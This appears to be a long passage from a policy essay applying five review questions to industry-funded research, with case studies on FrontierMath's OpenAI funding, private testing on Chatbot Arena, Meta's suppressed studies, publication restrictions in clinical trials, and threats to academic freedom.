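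Reproduction by a second team is a good answer to worries about the analysis. The pilot also makes it hard for Meta to know the results in advance, because researchers survey their participants only after reviewers have accepted the plan. But reproduction would not reveal a skew or gaps in the data, because the rules allow a second team only to repeat the same analysis of the same data.

Registered reports could be more effective if reviewers examined the data inventory along with the plan. The pilot's reviewers can already reject a study because the necessary data are unavailable. They could also require any paper that finds no harm to state in its abstract that the researchers did not know what the teenagers had seen.

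## Does the research give the company an advantage that harms others?

A company can give researchers complete data and not interfere with their work, yet still use the results to harm others. Kirkham's fourth question concerns what the company gains from a study and who is harmed by that gain.

Most industry research is meant to give the company an advantage, and most of it harms nobody. For example, if LinkedIn finds a better way to suggest contacts, it earns more because its members find jobs. A harmful corporate advantage is a gain that a company makes from research, or from controlling what others learn about it, at the expense of fair competition, consumers or effective regulation.

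A useful check is whether the company would still benefit if everyone else knew what it knows. A better product would still sell, but a high score on a test would lose most of its value if people knew the company had seen the test in advance. Publicity alone is not enough to fail a project. Brandon Yates, an independent researcher, argues in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (Yates, 2026) that AI companies use scientific papers to generate hype before they sell shares to the public. But a company may fairly advertise a real result, as long as it doesn't leave buyers and investors believing something false.

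### Fair competition

Research harms competition when it helps a company win customers, investors or staff for reasons unrelated to the quality of its products. A reviewer would look for privileges that rivals did not have, such as an early look at a test, the right to withdraw a bad score, or access to a competitor's confidential work. The project would pass if rivals had the same terms, and could also pass if the company disclosed its privilege and an outsider without that privilege confirmed the result.

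Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, are a good place to look for such privileges because a high score is valuable advertising.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It kept nearly all of them secret so that AI companies could not train their models on the answers. The next month, OpenAI said its o3 model could solve more than 25% of the problems. According to an article carried by Business Ghana, the next-best model had managed about 2%.

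OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except that it would see only the questions for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

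A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought the arrangement to wider attention that January. The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, released on the day of the o3 announcement, thanked OpenAI for its "support" but did not mention its access to the problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and according to The Decoder's summary of the post, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them about OpenAI's involvement. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

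Such a promise still allows a company that has the answers to score each new version of its model as often as it likes and keep whichever changes raise the score. Its rivals have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. Some commenters under the post worried about this more than about direct training, though they had no evidence that OpenAI had done it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally thought the 25% score was legitimate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

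Epoch published that test in April 2025, and o3 scored around 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. The two scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, and that OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better supporting software. The gap is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but better evidence that a company's own score may not describe the product its customers get.

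Whatever explains the score, the arrangement as it stood in December 2024 fails the test, because OpenAI compared o3 with its rivals on problems that OpenAI owned and the rivals had never seen, and the public did not know this.

The benchmark survived what the economist Paul Romer called "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now states the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access. The same page announces a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Secrecy may have helped those errors last, since Epoch could not show OpenAI's problems to outsiders without written permission. But a benchmark like this has to stay mostly secret, whoever pays for it.

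Epoch AI's work for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows that payment is not the main problem. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement, committed to publishing the results however the model performed, and disclosed the payment. It reported that Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest problems, partly because technical errors affected 8 of the 48.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

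Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, compares responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better response. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

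Private testing can help a company even if all its versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If *σ* is the standard deviation of that luck, the best of *N* identical versions will on average score too high by

Expected gain = *σ* × *c*(*N*)

where *c*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one version, about 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a *σ* of 10 points, a company that tested 27 identical versions and published the luckiest could expect to gain 20 points for nothing.

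Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Finding by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply |
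|---|---|
| In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points | The researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as votes arrive |
| Identical copies received different scores | The difference is within the margin of error |
| An unstated policy let a few preferred companies test privately | Any provider can do so if there is capacity, and the policy has been public since March 2024 |
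| Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data | Open models account for 40.9%, once models such as Llama are included |
| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | That result comes from a separate test with 500 fixed questions and an AI judge |

The disagreement about the size of the gain is mostly about *σ*. LMArena's 11 points imply a *σ* of about 5, whereas a gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies about 65. LMArena has the better case. The paper also gives another figure for its simulation, about 50 points from 20 versions, which is hard to reconcile with 100 points from 10.

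LMArena's reply about the margin of error is less convincing, because a company can exploit differences due to luck if it is allowed to discard its unlucky results. The dispute about open models is smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted models like Llama separately, at 29.7%. Adding the two categories gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's total.

New votes gradually correct a lucky score, but by then the company may already have had favourable headlines. LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if more than 10 versions had been tested privately in parallel. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first response had missed the main point. He objected that letting companies pick their best score encourages them to game the system and hides useful information about the other versions.

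LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company then sells the version that earned the score. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

The critics also had an interest in the outcome. Several worked for Cohere, an AI company that had submitted its own models to the Arena, and they disclosed this. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. A reviewer should ask the fourth question about a company's critics as well, although Cohere's stake doesn't make the analysis wrong.

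The project would be much easier to approve if the Arena adopted the researchers' main remedies, which are to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. Luck would still affect the scores, but readers could see how many attempts each company had made.

### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

AI companies are also starting to compete with the scientists who use their models. Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), about 950 agents had searched a massive DNA database.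 Nobody knew yet what the new system did, but CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as a repeated pattern in bacterial DNA, is now the basis of gene-editing medicines.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Hunt (2026) reported the dispute for CNN in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times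 article reprinted in The Irish Times.

Two teams can find the same pattern independently, so the match does not prove that information passed between them. A reviewer could learn more from the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents, the records of who opened customers' conversations, and the list of training data. An outside auditor could examine all three in confidence, without exposing either team's unpublished work.

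Even if Anthropic did nothing wrong, it creates a problem by both supplying software to scientists and competing with them to publish. Scientists who fear that Anthropic might publish first have a reason to keep their best ideas out of its software, which puts them at a disadvantage against rivals who use it freely. For a project like this to pass review, the company would need to separate its researchers from customers' data and let someone outside the company confirm that the separation works.

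### Consumers

Research harms consumers when a company uses what it has learned about them against their interests, or hides a danger from them. The same finding can often help or harm. If a platform discovers that lonely people scroll longest late at night, it could suggest that they take a break, or it could send them more notifications. The study's stated aim would probably be the same in both cases, so a reviewer would need to see how the product team planned to use the finding.

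Concealment is easier to document, at least after a lawsuit. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. The filing described Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the research company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts alleged that Meta then ended the project and blamed the results on negative media coverage, although some of its staff considered them valid. A Meta spokesperson said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

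Meta's explanation is plausible. People know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But Meta could have published the result with that warning or designed a better study. Instead it ended the research, which left users without the result or the reason to doubt it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe earlier examples at the same company. Documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen included internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. Other leaked documents show that by 2017 staff were concerned about children lying about their age to use virtual-reality products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such leaks probably indicate a much larger amount of suppressed research. They may be right, but people who leak documents choose the most damaging ones, so the leaks are a poor guide to how often research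 is suppressed.

A company's study of its users could pass review if the company commits in advance to how it will respond to any harm it finds. The commitment should set a deadline and name someone outside the company who will receive the finding. It need not require the company to publish every internal result, because disclosure matters most when people still face the danger. If a test shows that a feature upsets people and the company removes it before release, publishing the details may do little good.

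### Regulation

A study can be accurate and still help a company avoid regulation by drawing attention to a real cause of harm other than the company's product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction". For example, Coca-Cola funded research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in a Facebook study attributing polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm, and in industry research attributing some of social media's harm to people's negative beliefs about it.

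A smaller cause of a problem can be the better one to regulate. Suppose that people see 100 misleading posts a month, 70 because of whom they choose to follow and 30 because of the platform's algorithm. A study could truthfully report that users' choices matter more than twice as much as the algorithm, and a regulator who had read only that study might choose an education campaign over a rule for the algorithm. But if the campaign changes only 5% of users' choices, it will remove 3.5 posts, while a rule that halves the algorithm's contribution will remove 15.

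Companies also present courts with research they have funded. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon then helped to fund academic experiments with mock juries, which suggested that such awards were unpredictable. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon had paid for some of it. The court still reduced the award, by then $2.5 billion, to about $500 million, citing other evidence that punitive damages varied too much. The funded research may well have been right, but because the judges knew who had paid for it, they could look for evidence elsewhere.

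Disclosure is less useful when a company chooses which of its studies to publish. In December 2025, Wired reported that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team amid concerns about its independence. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Wired's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects, because it was responsible for putting the technology into the world. The company said it had expanded the team's scope.

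Kwon's answer is a good reason to do more than publish research, but not to publish less of it. The departures do not show that any published study was wrong, but if the sources were right, a government planning for job losses could read every paper from the team, find no errors, and still underestimate the losses.

To find this kind of harm, a reviewer would compare the studies a company started with those it published, and check whether its lobbyists or lawyers influenced which ones were published. The reviewer would also ask whether the research could have identified the company's own product as a cause. A project should pass if the researchers can publish whatever they find, the funding is disclosed, and the company cites the result to regulators along with its limits. A company that gives officials sound evidence against a bad rule is helping regulation to work, so this should not count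 as "deflecting regulatory oversight", which Kirkham mentions as an example of harm.

### The difficulty of prediction

One objection is that answering this question requires reviewers to forecast markets and politics. Under the long-range effects clause, American IRBs should leave such forecasts out of their decisions, and reviewers could let their own politics influence their predictions.

Reviewers can avoid much of this by considering only foreseeable uses that appear in contracts or plans. They could have found fault with FrontierMath without predicting the market for AI models, because the agreement gave one competitor ownership of the problems and control over whether the public learned of its role. The Arena's rules already let companies leave some scores unpublished. In both cases the unfairness came from how the research was done, before anyone applied its findings, so even the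 reasoning behind the clause gives reviewers little reason to ignore it.

The limit works less well for consumers. A contract may show that a company can suppress a result, as many ordinary confidentiality agreements do, but not whether it intends to. The limit also gives companies a reason to write less down. OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath was verbal, and a company and its researchers might make a less creditable agreement verbally too.

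Limiting reviewers to the documents works worst for harms to regulation. A plan to study how users spread misinformation could be innocent, and the company might decide only years later to cite the results against a proposed law. Fifty such studies and none on the algorithm could also distract attention from the algorithm, and no single contract would reveal this. To catch these harms, a reviewer would have to look beyond the documents and make the political predictions that the limit was supposed to avoid.

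## Does the arrangement threaten academic freedom?

Suppose an academic signs a fair contract with a social media company, receives complete data and reports that the company's product harms teenagers. The company asks for no changes to the paper, but the next year it turns down the academic's request for new data, and colleagues who rely on the same company notice. The study could pass Kirkham's first four questions. The fifth, whether there is a direct or indirect risk to academic freedom, also covers what happens afterwards to the researcher and to others who saw the refusal.

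### What academic freedom covers

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose what they study, reach their own conclusions, publish them and criticise powerful institutions, including their own, without harm to their careers. In the best-known American version, its 1940 statement of principles, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) held that university teachers have full freedom in research and in publishing the results, though research done for money should rest on an understanding with the university. A 1997 recommendation by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, adds freedom from institutional censorship and the freedom to express opinions about one's own institution. In England, the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 protects academics' freedom, within the law, to question received wisdom and put forward unpopular opinions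 without risking their jobs, privileges or chances of promotion at their university.

The English definition covers only what a university might do to its own staff, so it does not apply when a company, which is not the academic's employer, stops supplying data or funding.

Academic freedom is narrower than free speech, which belongs to everyone and protects even nonsense. Academic freedom comes with a scholar's job, and it allows other scholars to judge the work. A journal can reject a paper for bad statistics without violating academic freedom, but a sponsor violates it by blocking the same paper because the paper is embarrassing.

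None of the three statements covers scientists who work for companies. Their employer can choose their projects and keep the results, and most of them knew this when they took the job. But Kirkham argues that companies that benefit from academic conferences should respect the academic freedom of their researchers, or lose the right to submit papers and help run the events. A reviewer could reasonably ask for less. A company may decide what its staff work on, but if it presents their papers as science, it should not change the conclusions or forbid the authors to discuss the dangers.

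### Publication rights in clinical trials

The most direct threat is a contract that lets a company delay, edit or stop a publication. Medicine has the best figures on how common such terms are, because ethics committees keep clinical trial plans and researchers can sometimes see them.

Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain documents on 42 trials with industry involvement. Danish ethics committees had approved the trials in 2012 and 2013. The documents for 30 trials (71%) limited the investigators' right to publish. These included 29 of the 32 trials (91%) that companies fully sponsored, but only one of the ten to which a company had contributed money, staff or supplies.

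| What the company could do | Trials, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Review planned publications | 30 (71%) |
| Bar publication for a set period | 22 (52%) |
| Delay publication | 21 (50%) |
| Make comments that investigators could ignore | 14 (33%) |
| Make comments that investigators had to follow | 13 (31%) |

If a company's comments are binding, it can rewrite the conclusion. In 23 of the trials, the company could also stop the study early for any reason.

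The ethics committees approved all 42 trials, and none of the consent documents told patients about the limits on publication. Patients might have wanted to know, since many join a trial partly to help others. Approval by an ethics committee evidently does not ensure that the investigators can publish, which is a good reason for somebody to check separately whether they can.

The sample is small and the trials are more than a decade old, but the pattern was stable for a long time. Earlier Danish studies found limits in 40 of 44 industry trials approved in 1994 and 1995, and in 41 of 44 approved in 2004.

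A larger study suggests that readers seldom learn about these terms. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined 647 trial protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to reject manuscripts or at least to review them. The wording was often too vague to tell these two rights apart, so it is unclear how many companies could reject a manuscript. The researchers also compared the protocols with the published papers. In 25 cases the paper suggested that its authors had been free to publish, but in 18 of those the protocol contained a restriction.

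American universities reported more resistance. In a 2005 survey covered in California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*, 93% of institutions said they would refuse an agreement that barred researchers from publishing negative results. A university can refuse such a ban and still accept a sponsor's right to review or delay publication, so this result is compatible with the European figures. Some universities changed their rules after a scandal. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* recounts how Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop the University of California at San Francisco from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug Synthroid was no better than generic versions. After a similar case, the University of Toronto and its hospitals prohibited contracts that let sponsors suppress or censor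 results. Most American and Canadian research universities now allow only limited delays, usually under six months, for the sponsor to protect confidential information and apply for patents.

A similar count for AI or computing would be much harder, since contracts for such research rarely go to an ethics committee. The terms that METR and Apollo Research have disclosed show that AI companies negotiate over vetoes and redactions, but two evaluators that chose to publish their terms are a poor guide to other researchers' contracts.

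### The withdrawal of Timnit Gebru's paper

The best-known dispute over publication in AI happened inside a company. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. It said the paper's quality was inadequate, in particular because it ignored relevant research. Gebru objected and soon lost her job. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

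Kirkham argues that Google took over the job of peer review, which is to decide whether a paper is good enough. Companies do have reasons to check papers before submission, such as protecting trade secrets, and an internal reader may find real faults. But the conference's reviewers could have rejected the paper if it was weak. They accepted it, and it appeared in March 2021. The case shows why academic freedom needs its own question. A reviewer who looked only at the published study would have found nothing missing, but one of its authors had lost the job in which she could have written the next one.

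Some conferences responded by refusing Google's sponsorship. Kirkham's stronger remedy, refusing papers from researchers at such a company, would be a mistake because it would punish the scientists whose freedom the company had restricted and leave them with even fewer places to publish.

### Google DeepMind's non-disparagement clause

Google's researchers were in a similar dispute in November 2026 over what they can say after they leave. Some London contracts at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, bar employees from criticising Google even after their employment ends, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The investigation relied on one contract and interviews with two current employees. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They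 Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two researchers' resignations in October over Google's military work led British colleagues to check their own contracts. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that dozens of employees joined a discussion of the clause.

Google says it does not enforce the restriction against former employees. The company has dropped the restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. A spokesperson said the company had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

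That headline calls the clause an NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, but it is a non-disparagement agreement, and the difference matters to a reviewer. A non-disclosure agreement can be reasonable if it covers a defined set of secrets for a defined time. A non-disparagement agreement protects a reputation rather than information, and can forbid an opinion based entirely on public facts. It is hard to think of a security or privacy reason for putting one in a research contract.

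Google's assurance would be more convincing if it rewrote the old contracts, which should be easy if it never means to use the clause. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google may also have just left it in, as companies often do with outdated terms in old contracts. But a researcher deciding whether to speak has to consider what future managers might do, and an executive's promise is easier to withdraw than a contract. British law already cancels contract terms that would stop a worker from blowing the whistle on matters such as crime or a danger to health and safety, but it would be less help to someone who objects to a lawful military contract.

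In *AI's rebellion phase*, Fried and Mills (2026) reported in October that a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies were challenging executives, speaking out online and influencing policy. They can do this because the companies would struggle to replace them. Junior researchers lack this protection, and the elite researchers could lose it if their skills became less scarce.

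### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A company can also put legal pressure on people with whom it has no contract, as X did with its lawsuit over scraped data. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, large AI companies have also sent small non-profit organisations aggressive subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. Courts need evidence, so a subpoena may be legitimate even if the recipient is a critic. But complying takes lawyers and weeks of work, and sources may stop writing to a researcher who has to hand over emails. A special review could do almost nothing about this, because there is no arrangement to examine. At most, it could require a company that wants to take part in academic research to promise not to sue researchers for good-faith work.

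### The fear of losing support

A company can discourage criticism without threatening anyone. In Kirkham's account, technology companies influence academics' careers through grants, internships, jobs, data and their role in conferences. An academic who might lose any of these has a reason to avoid annoying the company. The resulting self-censorship is called a chilling effect, and fear of a lawsuit can also cause it.

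Universities strengthen the effect when they judge staff by how much grant money they bring in. Kirkham points out that company money raises the total, which raises the targets for everyone, including academics who would rather not take company money. A department may also add its own money to a small company grant to fund a whole doctorate, so that the company chooses the topic but pays only part of the cost.

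A simple calculation shows why the threat can work even if companies rarely carry it out. Suppose that a critical paper would advance a researcher's career by a benefit *b*, that losing the company's support would set it back by *L*, and that the chance of this happening is *p*. A researcher who cares only about career will stay silent if

*p* × *L* > *b*

If the paper is worth one month of progress and the loss would set the researcher back three years, a 3% chance of that loss is enough to deter publication, because 0.03 × 36 months is slightly more than one month. If everyone reasons this way, nobody will publish criticism and the company will never punish anyone, so a lack of retaliation doesn't show that researchers feel free. Real academics also care about the truth, and a damaging paper about a famous company can make a career. Both raise *b*, but probably less for a doctoral student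 looking for a job in industry than for a professor with tenure.

Kirkham's remedies mostly aim to reduce *L*:

- Universities would stop counting company funding as a sign of good performance, and would take a large share of it to pay for research that companies are unlikely to support.
- Companies would fund institutions instead of named individuals, after reviewers with no ties to them had judged anonymous proposals.
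- Public funders would choose projects first and match them with company partners afterwards, so that applicants would not need a friendly company in order to win.
- Conferences would create a separate, faster track for papers that expose wrongdoing, with paid reviewers and special checks for conflicts of interest.

Most of these are rules for whole institutions, and a reviewer of a single project could not impose them. The reviewer could still ask how much the researcher's income, data and students' prospects depend on the company, and whether the company has promised to continue its support whatever the study finds.

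### Evidence of a chilling effect

Kirkham thinks a chilling effect is likely but does not measure it. Measuring it is difficult because a decision not to write a paper leaves no record, and the people who know about the decision have a reason to keep quiet.

The simplest way to measure the chilling effect is an anonymous survey. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* describes a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% of whom had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of these, 28%, or about one in 18 of all those surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. This figure includes delays that sponsors imposed as well as self-censorship, so it is only an upper limit on how many of those surveyed censored themselves through long delays. It also leaves out research that they never began.

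*He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) asked researchers who had published health trials about specific ways in which a funder might have tried to suppress their findings. Asking about events is better than asking people whether they feel free. But the survey covered only published trials, so it would have missed any trial that a funder had completely suppressed. Only half of the researchers approached took part, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the survey. Much of the concern in the study was about government agencies with a stake in the results, so companies are not the only funders that may want to suppress a finding.

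Ithaka S+R (2026) asked American researchers about state laws and policies on "divisive concepts". Overall, 20% had avoided certain research topics because of state laws and policies, compared with 29% in states with such laws. One would expect this difference if the laws were responsible, although researchers in those states may differ in other ways. The comparison is good evidence that researchers change their topics under outside pressure, but it does not show that companies exert as much pressure as legislatures.

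An equivalent study of companies could compare answers to the same questions from researchers who depend on Google, on Meta, and on neither. If Google-supported researchers avoided criticising Google but freely criticised Meta, fear or loyalty would be a better explanation than a general preference for mild conclusions. Following the same researchers before and after they received support would also help to distinguish a chilling effect from industrial selection, which can occur without anyone changing their mind.

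### The Coalition's survey

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research published a survey of its members on 27 October 2026. Many of the AI researchers complained that developers lack transparency, and 55% of respondents said that their personal safety was getting worse. The Coalition describes legal threats from companies, cuts to government grants, and researchers who face deportation from the United States. It also reports that foundations fear retaliation from the Trump administration if they fund research on disinformation or discrimination. The Coalition argues that as this funding shrinks, funders with close connections to Silicon Valley have more influence, and that they prefer to fund research on distant threats from AI rather than present harms.

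These are serious complaints, but they are weak evidence for the effect Kirkham describes. The Coalition did not state in its announcement how many members it asked or how many answered. People join the Coalition partly because they are worried about corporate power, so they are more likely than other researchers to report problems with it. A lack of transparency makes research harder but does not punish researchers for doing it. The 55% figure also includes fear of governments and hostile strangers, as well as fear of companies.

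The members also take no money from large technology companies, so the survey leaves out the academics most exposed to the fear of losing a company grant. The members' answers are therefore weak evidence about that fear, though they are useful evidence about lawsuits and lost data.

The Coalition's previous report had a broader base, drawing on interviews, surveys and case studies from nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, according to CAAD's *independent tech researchers are under pressure*. *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research* noted that 85% in that earlier report named funding as their biggest challenge and nearly 70% reported threats to their safety or security. The lower figure of 55% in the later report does not mean that conditions improved, because it is the share of people who thought things were getting worse, not the share who reported threats.

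### Review as a restraint on research

A compulsory review would restrict academic freedom, since researchers would need permission to begin. Critics have long said this about institutional review boards (IRBs). The AAUP's *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013) argues that requiring researchers to get approval before they interview adults interferes with freedom of speech. Other people can ask a neighbour about voting without a board's permission. The report proposes exempting research on autonomous adults if it carries no more than minimal risk or consists entirely of speech or writing that both sides freely engage in, and letting researchers decide for themselves whether they qualify. The law professor Philip Hamburger has gone further and compared IRBs to the licensing of the press in seventeenth-century England.

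The committee's history of the exemptions is a warning to anyone designing a new review. The rules had included a list of exempt research since 1981, and for years few people complained that the rules infringed academic freedom. In 1995 the government recommended that researchers no longer decide whether their own work was exempt, though it had no official finding that they had been judging badly. Complaints then grew into what the committee calls a chorus.

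An earlier AAUP report, *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, was more favourable to review. It concluded that review does not in itself violate academic freedom, because scholars have a duty not to harm their subjects and no right to public money unless they promise to respect that duty. Boards would violate academic freedom if they banned research they found offensive, as some people might want them to do with studies of abortion or of race and intelligence.

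This milder position defends IRBs better than it defends a review of effects on society. People broadly agree that a researcher should not injure a subject, but they disagree about whether a study that weakens the case for regulating a company is harmful. A panel that could refuse such a study would come close to banning an offensive conclusion. Kirkham's position is also awkward. He calls the ordinary grant system "an effective form of censorship" because senior academics decide what junior ones can do, and by that standard a tribunal with the power to stop research would be censorship too.

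Another objection is that academics are adults who choose their partners, so a tribunal has no obvious reason to interfere if a professor is happy to let a company read a draft. Some academics do have a real choice, and a bad contract may be better than no data. But the choice is often between the company's terms and no study. In a survey of 108 American medical centres around the start of 2002, university lawyers said they felt "powerless" to alter sponsors' contracts, according to HealthDay. At a typical centre in the survey, only 1% of agreements guaranteed researchers in studies at several hospitals independent access to all the data, Duke Health reported. The professor's consent also does not cover the doctoral students who will work under the contract, or readers who assume that the researchers could have published a different answer.

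A common rule can give researchers more freedom in this situation. A university that refuses a veto may lose the project to one that accepts it. If every university must refuse, the company has to drop the veto or do without academic partners. Toronto's policy applied this principle across the university's affiliated hospitals.

### Reviewing contracts instead of conclusions

A review could avoid most of the censorship objection by examining the contract and ignoring the research question and the expected findings. The reviewers would not need to know whether a study was likely to help or embarrass the company. They would check that:

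- the company cannot stop publication or make its comments binding;
- any delay is short, has a fixed end, and serves only to remove defined secrets or apply for a patent;
- nobody has to promise not to criticise the company, during the project or afterwards;
- the company cannot end funding or access early because it dislikes the results;
- students can use their work in a thesis, and can leave the project without penalty.

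The reviewers could reject a clause but not a topic. The project could begin once their deadline had passed, and researchers could appeal their decisions. Federal rules do not require universities to offer appeals, but the 2013 committee found that every scholarly association in its sample that mentioned appeals thought universities should have to.

The review should also apply only to people who have a negotiated agreement with a company. Industry research, broadly defined, includes work by academics who merely pay for a chatbot or collect public posts. Making them wait for approval would burden the company's critics more than its partners, and the company could exploit the delay. To avoid repeating the mistake of 1995, researchers could declare for themselves that they have no agreement, with penalties for lying.

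This design answers the complaint that reviewers would judge ideas, but it still restricts academics in some ways. If a company refuses to drop its veto, the study will not happen, and an academic who would have accepted the terms loses the chance to do it. That loss seems justified when the company wants a veto over conclusions. It is harder to justify over a minor clause about the length of a delay, where publicly declaring the clause might be enough.

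Contract review would have caught the binding comments in the Danish trials, and it would catch a clause like DeepMind's if a company put one in an agreement with academics. It would do little about a chilling effect, because a company can hold criticism against a researcher when it next awards grants, whatever the current contract says. In the example of the academic who lost access to data, the first contract was fair, and the company refused access after it ended. A reviewer could have asked for longer guaranteed access, or for someone outside the company to decide on renewals, but neither would protect a student who hopes to work at the company.

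## The five questions applied to the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies

Around the November 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of American academics studied how Facebook and Instagram affect voters. Meta let the academics run experiments on its live platforms and accepted limits on its control over the results. An outside observer followed the work for three years, so there are unusually good records for testing Kirkham's five questions.

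### How the project worked

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose its 15 other members, as Iyer explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The team planned 17 papers with Meta's researchers. The first four appeared in July 2023, and at least ten had appeared by November 2026.

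Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money for their work. They also declined to become temporary Meta employees, a common way for outsiders to get a company's raw data. Meta's staff therefore kept the data on individual users. The academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

These details come from an interview with Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, published as *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). Wagner was the project's rapporteur, and his job was to judge whether Meta had captured the research. He observed about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents.

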